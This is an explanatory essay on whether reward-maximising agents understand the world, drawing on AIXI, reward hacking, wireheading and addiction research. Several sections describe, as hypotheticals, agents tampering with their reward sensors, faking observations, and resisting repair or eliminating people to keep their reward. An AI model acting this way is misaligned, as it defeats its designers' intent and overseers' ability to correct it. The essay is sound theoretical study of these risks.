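# Does Maximising Reward Amount to Understanding the World?

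## What does it mean to ask whether a reward maximiser understands the world?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems which learn by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called reward. The score rises when things go well and falls when they go badly. Some researchers think this comes close to a general theory of intelligence. In their view, a system that could earn a high score in every situation would be as intelligent as anything could be. An older idea is that being intelligent means having accurate beliefs about the world and about oneself. The two ideas often pick out the same systems, but they may not always do so.

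### A robot and its dirt sensor

In reinforcement learning, a robot that cleans a two-room flat is an *agent*, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Everything else, including the flat, the dust and the cat, is its *environment*. Once a second the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as driving forward, turning or running the brush. It also receives a number from a dirt sensor on its underside, ranging from 0 for a filthy patch of floor to 1 for a clean one. This number is the *reward signal*, the measure of success built into the robot's design.

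Designers use a numerical reward to tell an agent what its task is because they often can't explain it in words. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that nobody can explain a trick to a dog, but a trainer can give it treats for doing the trick. The dog's goal in a narrow sense is always the treat, but in a broad sense it is whatever the trainer chooses to reward.

The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action, given what it has observed. A policy can be as crude as "turn left after every bump". The robot may also have a *world model*, which is whatever in it predicts what will happen after each possible action, such as that going through the door leads to the kitchen or that driving over the rug will tangle the brush. It can do without a world model, because some learning methods estimate only how much reward follows each action in each situation. Laurent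 Orseau, who works on theoretical models of general intelligence, told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that such methods can be called "blind", since they learn what to do without learning about their environment. The robot's "beliefs" are shorthand for the contents of its world model, so a blind robot has hardly any beliefs that could be right or wrong.

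A *reward maximiser* is an agent that chooses its actions to make its expected future reward as large as possible. The purest example is a theoretical agent.

### AIXI

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes its basic loop, in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI is special because of how it chooses the action.

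AIXI begins with every environment that a computer program could describe. It gives environments with shorter programs larger starting weights, so it treats simple worlds as more probable than complicated ones. As observations come in, environments that predicted them badly lose weight to those that predicted them well. For each action it could take, AIXI then averages the reward across all the futures that the remaining environments allow, by weight, assuming it will keep choosing as well as it can. It takes the action with the highest average and repeats the process. Nobody can run this procedure, because no program can compute the weights exactly.

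AIXI, running inside the cleaning robot, would consider endlessly many hypotheses, including that the flat is ordinary, that the cat carries dust about and that the sensor is faulty. That makes it a formidable predictor, and Orseau, in the interview with Muehlhauser, lists "understanding" among the properties of cognition that AIXI unifies. But Aslanides explains in *AIXIjs*, an online guide to agents of this family, that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the truth, while the policy itself need not converge to the best one available. The robot could learn exactly how well it does in the hall but explore too little to find out what it could have earned in the kitchen.

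AIXI also has no task until someone supplies the rewards. Orseau (2011) objects in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that an agent that relies on a "teacher" to define its rewards is not fully autonomous.

### Intelligence as reward across many environments

Shane Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, built their definition of machine intelligence on the same materials. They collected definitions from psychologists and found that most describe an individual who interacts with surroundings it does not fully know and succeeds there by some standard. They boiled these down to one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula for an agent with policy $\pi$ turns this sentence into a number:

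$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $E$ is the set of environments: all those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The cap keeps the sum finite and spares Legg and Hutter from having to choose how much less a late reward should count than an early one.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. This is the "ability to achieve goals".
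- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, in essence the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Every extra bit of length halves it.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one scores 0.9 × 2⁻³, or about 0.11. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one scores 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, which is less than a hundredth as much. This is why the chess computer Deep Blue does badly on the measure. A very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward outranks it, because it can use that table almost anywhere. AIXI has the highest possible score, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI.

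There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter cannot weight them equally, and some must count for more than others. To choose the weights, they appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for applying Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition, and Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can shift with the programming language used to measure length. For the present question, though, the weights matter less than the quantity they multiply, because the formula would add up reward under any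 weighting.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of $\Upsilon$, their measure of intelligence, any term for what the agent believes. They considered a 1921 definition of intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and asked whether a library is intelligent. In their view, knowledge has to be useful for something. They apply the same reasoning to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a closed room produces fluent Chinese replies by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. They answer that if understanding makes no measurable difference to performance, it is of no practical concern. If it does, $\Upsilon$ already measures it in part, because $\Upsilon$ covers all well-defined situations.

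### Intelligence as accuracy

In the other sense of "intelligent", an agent is intelligent to the degree that it has an accurate picture of the world and of itself, whether or not that accuracy increases its reward. For the robot, this includes the layout of the flat, the state of the floor, and facts about itself, such as how much charge it has, whether its sensor works, and what it will do next. We will use "understanding" to mean this kind of accuracy, and near the end we will discuss the harder question of what understanding requires beyond true beliefs.

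Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction between epistemic rationality, which concerns believing what the evidence supports, and instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing what serves one's goals. The distinction also appears in current proposals for building AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends a "Scientist AI", a system trained to form the best possible understanding of its data, and contrasts it with agents that act on the world to reach goals. The proposal makes sense only if a system can, at least in principle, understand the world without pursuing goals in it.

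Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, sees no such gap between maximising reward and understanding the world. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the problem of intelligence "is to understand your world", and that reinforcement learning is about exactly that. This view has some merit, because an agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions has to find out what those consequences are, and mistakes can do serious harm. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who takes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

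### The argument

The case for keeping reward and understanding apart fits into a few steps.

1. A reward maximiser takes whichever course it expects to bring the most reward.
2. In some environments, the most rewarding course leads to a state in which the agent learns nothing more, or in which its observations deceive it.
3. If the agent identifies that course, it will take it, at the expense of its accuracy.
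4. Understanding requires accuracy whichever way reward points.
5. So an agent can succeed completely at maximising reward and still fail to understand. Maximising reward and understanding are different things.

In the flat, a glossy tile is enough for step 2. Suppose one tile beside the fridge is so shiny that the dirt sensor always reads 1 there. Cleaning takes the robot across dirty patches and earns it, say, 0.8 a second on average, while sitting on the tile earns 1. A reward maximiser that has discovered the tile will stay on it for good and never see the flood in the next room. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a stranger case, in which a "delusion box" lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Legg and Hutter write that their framework would become meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, so they place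 the source of reward in the environment.

The conclusion is only that maximising reward and understanding the world are not identical, and a single good counterexample is enough to show that. Reward maximisers may still usually understand a great deal. The robot had to explore the flat and learn how its sensor responds to shine before it could exploit the tile, so reaching the uninformative state may involve a good deal of accurate learning.

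Step 3 is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that stops learning does not become wrong just by stopping. The parked robot still has its old map, which will go out of date only as the flat changes. A follower of Legg and Hutter can also object that the tile is a peculiarity of one flat. Their measure adds up reward over every computable environment, and in a great many of those an ignorant agent will get less reward because of its ignorance. The strength of that reply depends on how much an agent can get wrong without losing reward, and in some environments it can get a lot wrong. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a rich and complex world that gives the maximum reward no matter what the agent does. In that world, doing nothing is as good as any other policy, and the agent need not be able to predict what it will see next.

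### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a reward maximiser does not really understand the world may mean any of these:

- The agent does not care about truth. Accuracy is no part of what it pursues, though it may pick up true beliefs as a means.
- The agent's beliefs are false.
- Reward is not what "intelligent" means.

People easily move from one of these claims to another and can mistake evidence for one for evidence for all of them, but the robot example shows that each can be true without the others.

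The robot on its tile could have a flawless world model. It would correctly represent the kitchen floor as filthy and its sensor as unable to detect dirt on the glossy tile, which is why it sits there. Anyone who defines intelligence by reward could call it highly intelligent without contradiction. But it would still have no interest in truth beyond what it needs to keep getting reward on the tile. Ring and Orseau argue more generally that reward-seeking agents have no inherent interest in their environment, "but only in some inner value".

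The robot could still form a false belief if its aim were instead to draw an accurate map of the flat, whatever reward that earned. If someone leaned a large mirror against the wall of the hall, the robot might add a second hall behind it. Finding that a reward maximiser has a false belief therefore proves little about whether pursuing reward caused the mistake. One would have to show that an agent with the same sensors and experience, but with truth as its aim, would have avoided it.

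If the mirror is removed and ceiling cameras show the map-making robot both rooms, it gets every detail right. The cameras provide all the truth it seeks, so its policy is to wait in its dock forever. Its $\Upsilon$ will be very low, because an agent that never does anything gets little reward except where reward requires no action. Anyone who still calls this robot intelligent must mean something other than reward by the word. Legg and Hutter would not call it intelligent, since they write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". No measurement of the robot could settle that disagreement, because both sides agree about everything it believes and does.

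### Aiming at reward and learning from it

All this concerns agents that aim at reward. Most systems that engineers build with reinforcement learning have only learned from it. Suppose the makers train the cleaning robot in a test flat, with a program that strengthens whichever tendencies came before high sensor readings. After a million runs, they remove the dirt sensor and put the robot on sale. The robot no longer has a reward signal to maximise, but it keeps cleaning because of the habits that the signal shaped.

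*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training a system with reward does not normally make it pursue reward. Rewarding a system for picking up rubbish strengthens the parts of it that recognise rubbish and go after it, but the system need not come to value the reward signal itself. In slides on natural agents, de Font Reaulx similarly distinguishes reward as the input that updates an agent's estimates of value from reward as the thing the agent is trying to get. On this account, standard reinforcement learning assumes that one quantity plays both roles, while in animals different things play them. The essay makes a general claim, so it does not rule out a trained agent that pursues its reward, and each system has to be examined to find out whether it does.

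So step 1 of the argument is true of AIXI by construction, but it may be false of the robot in the shop. If the robot never came near a shiny tile in training, it may have learned to seek out dust, in which case it will roll straight over the tile. A weaker worry still applies to such a robot, because training pushes a world model towards accuracy only where errors reduce reward. So a robot whose reward never depended on the ceiling may not model the ceiling at all.

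## What would a reward maximiser do if it could set its own reward?

The robot that parks on a glossy tile exploits its dirt sensor but does not tamper with it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success, without doing the intended task. In another example from Ring and Orseau, designers want a robot to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that it can do both by driving in circles.

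*Reward hijacking*, also known as wireheading, goes further because the agent takes control of the reward signal itself. The cleaning robot would do this if it rewired its dirt sensor to send a 1 whatever the floor looked like. Ring and Orseau (2011) work out which kinds of agent would hijack their reward if nothing stopped them.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into two parts. The *inner environment* is the ordinary world, which for the robot is the flat. The *delusion box* sits between that world and the agent, and everything the agent observes passes through it. Each step runs as follows:

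1. The agent sends out an action with two parts. One is an ordinary action for the inner environment, such as driving forward, and the other is a program $d$ for the box to run.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation, $o^e$.
3. The box runs the program on that observation and hands the result, $o = d(o^e)$, to the agent.

The agent receives only $o$. At the start, the program changes nothing, so $o$ and $o^e$ are the same. The box stands for anything that would let an agent tamper with its own inputs, including access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

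The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts, so it has to find the box by trying things. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as their argument requires. This assumption can fail, because agents of the AIXI family can explore too little. The result covers what an agent does with the box once it has found it, but not how likely it is to find it.

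### Agents that differ only in what they aim at

All the agents in the paper are variations on AIXI, and they learn and plan in the same way. At step $t$, each takes the action that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \geq t} w(t,k)\, u(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the *history* up to step $k$, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. The utility function $u$ gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the horizon function $w$ sets how much a score at a future step counts now. Agents differ only in these two functions.

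| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight of future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it has just received | 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet its goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with every step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | Same as for the reward-seeking agent |

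Ring and Orseau argue that all three agents will use the box, and that only a fourth, the knowledge-seeking agent, will avoid using it constantly. Its utility is what it learns about its environment. The table suggests why the other three use the box. Each gets its score from what reaches it through the box, so it can control its score by controlling the box.

### When the reward-seeking agent switches

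Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects if it leaves the box alone. The agent compares two courses of action.

If it tries to use the box and the box exists, it can program a reward of 1 at every step. If there is no box, the attempt may earn nothing. The expected reward from trying is therefore at least $P \times 1 = P$.

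If it ignores the box and the box exists, it earns $\bar r$. If there is no box, it earns at most 1, the maximum reward. Ignoring the box is therefore worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$.

The agent must prefer the box once the least it can expect from trying exceeds the most it can expect from abstaining:

$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(2 - \bar r) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

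For a robot that gets no reward from cleaning, the threshold is 0.5, so it will reach for the box by the time it thinks the box more likely than not to exist. The threshold is about 0.67 for a robot that averages 0.5, and about 0.91 for one that averages 0.9. A robot that already does well by cleaning has little to gain from switching and more to lose, so it can wait for stronger evidence. But the threshold stays below 1 unless cleaning already gives the maximum reward, so raising the reward for cleaning to anything less than the maximum delays the switch without preventing it.

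These figures are upper limits. Ring and Orseau say only that the agent switches "no later than" this point, and they deliberately make the calculation unfavourable to the box by assuming that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. In a real choice, the box could be worth trying at a much lower probability. Suppose the robot plans 1,000 seconds ahead, averages 0.9 a second by cleaning, and can find out in one second whether the box works. It then risks 0.9 of reward for a possible gain of about 100, so the attempt is worthwhile once $P$ is above roughly 0.9%.

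### Why goals and predictions don't help

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal, but it can still prefer to fake success because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of its observations. Suppose the goal is to see two spotless rooms through the camera. Cleaning them takes 10 steps, while the box could produce a convincing sequence of images in 3. The agent's horizon halves the value of success with each step, so honest success has value $2^{-10}$ and faked success has value $P \times 2^{-3}$. The agent prefers the fake if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. If faking saved only one step, the agent would prefer it only if $P$ exceeded one half.

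The argument about the prediction-seeking agent depends on how many mistakes it must make. Each time it predicts wrongly, it can discard at least half of the total weight of the environments it still considers possible. It may therefore make about 1,000 errors before it learns the details of an environment with a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$. The environments that contain a delusion box have a larger combined weight, say $2^{-20}$, so the agent needs only about 20 errors to conclude that there is a box. It then programs the box to show something perfectly predictable, such as a blank screen, and makes no more errors.

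This is the more surprising of the two results, because predicting well seems so close to understanding. An agent that aims at a high prediction score can get one by learning how the world works or by arranging to see only what is easy to predict, and the second is easier in a complicated world.

Ring and Orseau present these claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they acknowledge are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. The algebra for the reward-seeking agent is sound if we grant that the agent has become confident enough. The argument about prediction is closer to a sketch, since it moves quickly from the agent knowing that some box exists to the agent knowing how to program it. This part of the paper also treats the agents as indestructible, an assumption that Ring and Orseau drop when they discuss survival.

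### Can the agent learn what the reward was for?

The designers meant the dirt sensor to tell the robot about the floor. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that even a very clever robot could not work out from its observations whether its goal is a clean floor or a high reward. An agent that learns its goal this way "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever state of the world the designers meant it to report.

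In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic screen always displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the screen, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. Reward could equal the number on the screen, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or the number the camera films, which is the *proximal* model.

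As long as nothing comes between the camera and the screen, both models fit every reward the agent has had. To test which is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because numbers can reach it only through the camera. Experiments like this can refute the distal model but never the proximal one.

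One interviewer suggested showing the agent these pieces of paper during training and telling it that they don't count. Cohen answers that the designers would have to tell it through some further signal, perhaps a button that marks a reward as invalid. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which still fits all the data. He concedes that enough additions like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never gives it much weight, and he would like to see people investigate this.

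### What the argument assumes

Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay a small price for useful information.
3. It does not start out finding the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
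5. Its possible actions are rich enough to include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it can win.

The first four lead to an agent that runs the test and adopts the proximal model. The last two concern what happens when people object.

Cohen gives cases in which the assumptions fail. He designed an agent that violates the second. A program that can only move chess pieces violates the third, because "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the planet Earth, a computer and a circuit that registers wins. The program would also struggle to test the more complicated hypothesis by moving pieces. An agent that tries to maximise only its next five rewards violates the fourth, because a test would take up much of that period.

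The chess case shows how much an agent's behaviour depends on what its actions can affect. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) also describes an agent rewarded for winning at chess, and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent one would alter its sensors to report the maximum reward. That agent has limbs that can affect its sensors as well as the board, while Cohen's can only make legal moves. More intelligence would make Everitt and Hutter's agent more likely to tamper with its sensors, but it might only make Cohen's better at chess.

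The argument also faces the objection that training a system with reward does not normally make it pursue reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. In each new game it must work out what raises the score, so it has to treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations. He doubts that a system could beat every human at maximising reward without trying to. He concedes most of the objection for a system with one narrow task. He would say that a chess-playing system "believes" reward comes from winning, and his critics would say that it just wants to win, but he thinks the two descriptions are equivalent. His reply is therefore stronger for an agent that must keep discovering new goals than for a robot that only cleans one flat.

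Everitt and Hutter try to stop the agent from tampering with its reward by having it treat reward as evidence about its designers' true utility function, the scores they would give to states of the world. They show that this alone is not enough, because the agent still values each action exactly as a reward maximiser would, so it will tamper with the evidence to make things appear to be going well. They therefore compare the reward the agent expects to observe in a given state with the reward it thinks the true utility function would give that state. If the agent rigs its sensor, it is certain of observing a 1 but has no comparable confidence that the state deserves a 1. Everitt and Hutter forbid every action that would create such a gap, and they prove that the agent's remaining choices depend on the state of the world and no longer on the reward signal.

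The proof covers an agent that acts once. It also requires designers to supply suitable starting beliefs about the true utility function, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that reliably. Their result is compatible with Cohen's argument because the agent's belief that reward stands for something else comes from its designers, not from observation.

### The Lebowski theorem

The popular version of these ideas is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the contented idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Handelman (2018) reposted it in April 2018 in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as an answer to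 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how much work that involved and make itself stop caring about paperclips. The post traces the idea to Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a smart machine first considers whether it would be easier to do a task or to get out of it.

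The theorem is false as a claim about every superintelligent AI, or at least it assumes what it needs to prove. An agent that wants paperclips, rather than a signal that reports paperclips, would reject the hack because it would lead to too few of them. Everitt and Hutter's paper includes agents of this type, credited to Hibbard, whose formula for choosing actions does not include the reward signal. A defender of the theorem can fairly ask how engineers would produce such an agent if they can only reward it when a counter goes up. The dispute then returns to Cohen's two models.

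Even an agent that does aim at reward has no reason to avoid a "harder" option unless the extra effort reduces its reward. People avoid effort because they find it unpleasant, but a reward maximiser need not. Cohen makes this point about energy, saying that people have a sense that spending it is bad and that it is unclear how anyone would build that sense into an agent.

The most serious reply is that an agent may still have to act in the world to protect its reward. Suppose the robot has rigged its sensor and now receives a 1 every second, but its owner will come home in an hour and repair the sensor. A robot that plans only a few seconds ahead can sit idle, but one that plans a year ahead would do better to lock the door. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smiling person. The agent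 glues a photograph of a smile over the lens and may then eliminate anyone who might peel it off.

There is also no obvious point at which such an agent has done enough. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says it would act to raise its chance of keeping full reward for a million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, for instance by preparing for a comet. So the Lebowski theorem is most plausible for a short-sighted agent with an easy hack available. For a far-sighted agent, taking the reward may be simple, but keeping it could be harder than the agent's intended task. How far the agent would get against human resistance depends on Cohen's last two assumptions, which are forecasts with no support from the mathematics.

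### A choice that needs no mistake

All these arguments are about what an agent aims at. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, like the robot on its tile, can prefer the number to the clean floor without being wrong about anything. Everitt and Hutter's chess player can be completely unsure which positions count as wins and still predict perfectly that a rigged sensor will report a 1, which is why it rigs the sensor. A player with false beliefs about its own sensors would be more likely to bungle the attempt. Cohen's agent, too, is right that its reward comes from whatever the camera sees. It could even know exactly what its designers had hoped for and still act the same way, since that knowledge would not make any other action yield more reward.

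The box does not have to corrupt the agent's picture of the world either. The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave the camera image unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, a contrast Ring and Orseau draw when they compare their agents with drug users. Even these agents need not be fooled, because an agent's history includes its actions, including the programs it gave the box. If a robot orders a blank screen, its history records that order, so an ideal reasoner would not conclude from the blank screen that the flat had gone dark.

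A robot that sees only a blank screen learns nothing new about the kitchen, because the screen looks the same whether the kitchen is dry or flooded. An agent with a poor memory might come to believe what the box showed it, but Ring and Orseau's agents remember everything, so their argument doesn't establish what would happen to a more ordinary agent. The reward-seeking robot still has a working camera and could notice the flood at once. Whether it would look into the kitchen depends on whether anything there could interrupt its reward.

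## How far does the comparison with drug use hold?

Ring and Orseau compare an agent that turns up its own reward to a drug user. They add that, unlike a human user, their reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information from the world. They see a closer resemblance to people in the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which blind themselves.

People say that drug users "lose touch with reality", which can mean several things. Someone unconscious on heroin has lost *contact* with the world, because he no longer perceives it. Someone who wrongly insists that he could stop tomorrow has lost *accuracy*. Someone who knows that the rent is due and spends the money on cocaine has lost *concern* for things other than the drug. The reward-seeking agent keeps its contact and its accuracy. It never had any concern for things other than reward to lose, whereas most people who become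 addicted once cared about a great deal else.

The agent would also look after itself better than many drug users do. Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that agents are indestructible by letting the environment rewrite an agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, the best possible reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The delusion box already gives it full reward at every step, so it only has to keep its code intact. Survival is harder for agents that blind themselves, since they need information to stay alive. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent might first hide, or eliminate whatever threatens it, before turning to the box.

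### Rats at the lever

The word "wireheading" goes back to an accident at McGill University in 1953. The psychologist James Olds had put an electrode into a rat's brain and was using a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current while it wandered about. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

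Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats deliver the current themselves. They put each of 15 rats in a box with a lever that switched on its electrode, and disconnected the current for some periods as a comparison. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, spent 75% to 92% of the time pressing when the lever worked. One rat averaged 742 presses an hour with the current on and almost none with it off.

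The effect depended on where the electrode was. In an early survey of 76 points in the brain, rats worked to stimulate 36 of them, avoided stimulation at 11 and showed no preference at the rest. At the most effective points, rats crossed electrified grids to reach the lever, and some starved when they had only a short period each day to choose between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever through a 48-hour test until they were exhausted.

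In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment, since in both cases an action raises reward directly. The analogy holds for the lever, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the rats believed anything false. A rat that stops pressing soon after the current fails has learned quite accurately what the lever does. The starving rat had food available and did not go to it, which looks like a loss of concern for food. It also lost some contact with the world, but only because it stayed at the lever and didn't explore.

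### Wanting and liking

Pleasure and the urge to get more can each occur without the other, so the rats may have pressed without enjoying the current. Some human patients did report pleasure. A man known as B-19, whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath treated around 1972, described warmth and alertness and protested when Heath's team took the device away.

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pleasure of having something *liking*, and the pull that makes an animal work for it *wanting*. They measure liking in rats by facial expression, because rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Most addictive drugs increase dopamine, a chemical messenger. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding,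 yet they still licked their lips when sugar reached their mouths. Robinson and Berridge had proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive and leaves liking unchanged or weaker. On that theory, a person can crave a drug while knowing that she no longer enjoys it.

AIXI has no such division. Its reward is a number, and it chooses actions only by how much reward it expects from them.

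### A learning signal that never reaches zero

The neuroscientist David Redish gave a mathematical account of how craving could outgrow any benefit in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). He started from temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate $V(S)$ of the future reward to expect from each situation $S$. When it moves on to the next situation, $S'$, it calculates a prediction error $\delta$, the difference between what it found and what it expected:

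$$\delta = \gamma^{d}\,[R(S') + V(S')] - V(S)$$

$R$ is the reward, and $\gamma^{d}$ discounts it for a delay of $d$. The learner adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the error to its estimate, $V(S)$. Once the learner predicts the reward correctly, the error is zero and the estimate stops changing.

Brief bursts of dopamine in the brain behave much like $\delta$. Redish reasoned that a drug such as cocaine, which raises dopamine chemically, adds an amount $D$ that the user's expectations can't cancel:

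$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^{d}\,[R(S') + V(S')] - V(S) + D,\; D\}$$

The error can no longer fall below $D$, so every use raises the estimate. Suppose that food and a drug each give an immediate reward of 1 and nothing of value afterwards, that the learner adds half of each error to its estimate, and that $D$ is 0.2.

| Times taken | Estimated value of the food | Estimated value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
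| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.75 |

From the fourth use on, the estimate for the drug climbs by 0.1 every time. It keeps climbing because of the "max" in the equation. If the drug only added 0.2 to the ordinary error, the estimate would settle at 1.2, where it would cancel the extra signal.

Redish's addict fails to maximise reward because it overvalues the drug. After 100 uses it values the drug at 10.75, although each use has brought a reward of 1, or 1.2 if $D$ is counted as reward. It would therefore choose the drug over something truly worth 5. Ring and Orseau's agent does maximise reward, and its expectations are accurate: with the delusion box, it expects a reward of 1 at every step and gets it.

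Redish's equation also predicts that *blocking* should not happen with a drug that always produces a positive error. In blocking, a rat that has already learned that a tone signals food normally learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone, because the food is no surprise. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested the prediction with cocaine in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking did occur. Lenoir and colleagues (2007) found in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* that 94% of their rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to intravenous cocaine, which is hard to reconcile with a value that rises without limit. The model is better taken as one way that learning could go wrong than as a settled account of addiction.

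Even if Redish were right, $V$ would not quite be a belief. It belongs to the kind of learning Orseau called "blind", which records how good an option is but not why. A person can have an inflated value for cocaine in one part of her brain and an accurate opinion of it in another.

### What addicted people know

Some evidence does show a loss of accuracy. In *Impaired insight in cocaine addiction* (2010), Moeller and colleagues had people repeatedly choose which kind of picture to look at, including pictures of cocaine, and then asked which kind they had chosen most. Recent cocaine users misreported their own choices more than healthy volunteers did. US government surveys regularly find that more than nine in ten people with an untreated substance use disorder don't think they need treatment. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues in *Denial in Addiction* (2016) that denial helps explain why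 people keep using a drug that is ruining their lives, since someone who doesn't accept that the drug is the cause has less reason to stop.

The survey figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can know they are addicted and still think treatment would be useless, or not want it. The picture experiment measures insight more directly, but it doesn't show whether cocaine impaired people's insight or whether people with less insight are more likely to keep taking it. Wishful thinking and the wish to avoid shame could produce denial without any chemical damage.

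Many users know what the drug is doing to them. *Quitting Smoking Among Adults* (Babb et al., 2017) reported that 68% of adult smokers in the United States wanted to stop, about 55% had tried during the previous year and only about 7% had recently succeeded. Most of these people already know that cigarettes are harmful. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an "unwilling addict" who hates his addiction, struggles against it and takes the drug anyway. Such a person also differs from AIXI, which does not judge the goal it pursues.

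Addiction gives only limited support to the claim that pursuing reward ruins understanding. Addicted people often hold false beliefs, but people can become and stay addicted without them. The reward-seeking agent has even less reason to hold false beliefs, because its probabilities follow from its history and it has no shame to avoid.

### Why someone might refuse

Most people who know that a drug would bring intense pleasure don't take it. Hibbard explains by introspection why he doesn't. Using his model of the world, he predicts that methamphetamine would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. He makes the decision by his current values, which include both, so he counts that future as bad even though he might be content with it after taking the drug.

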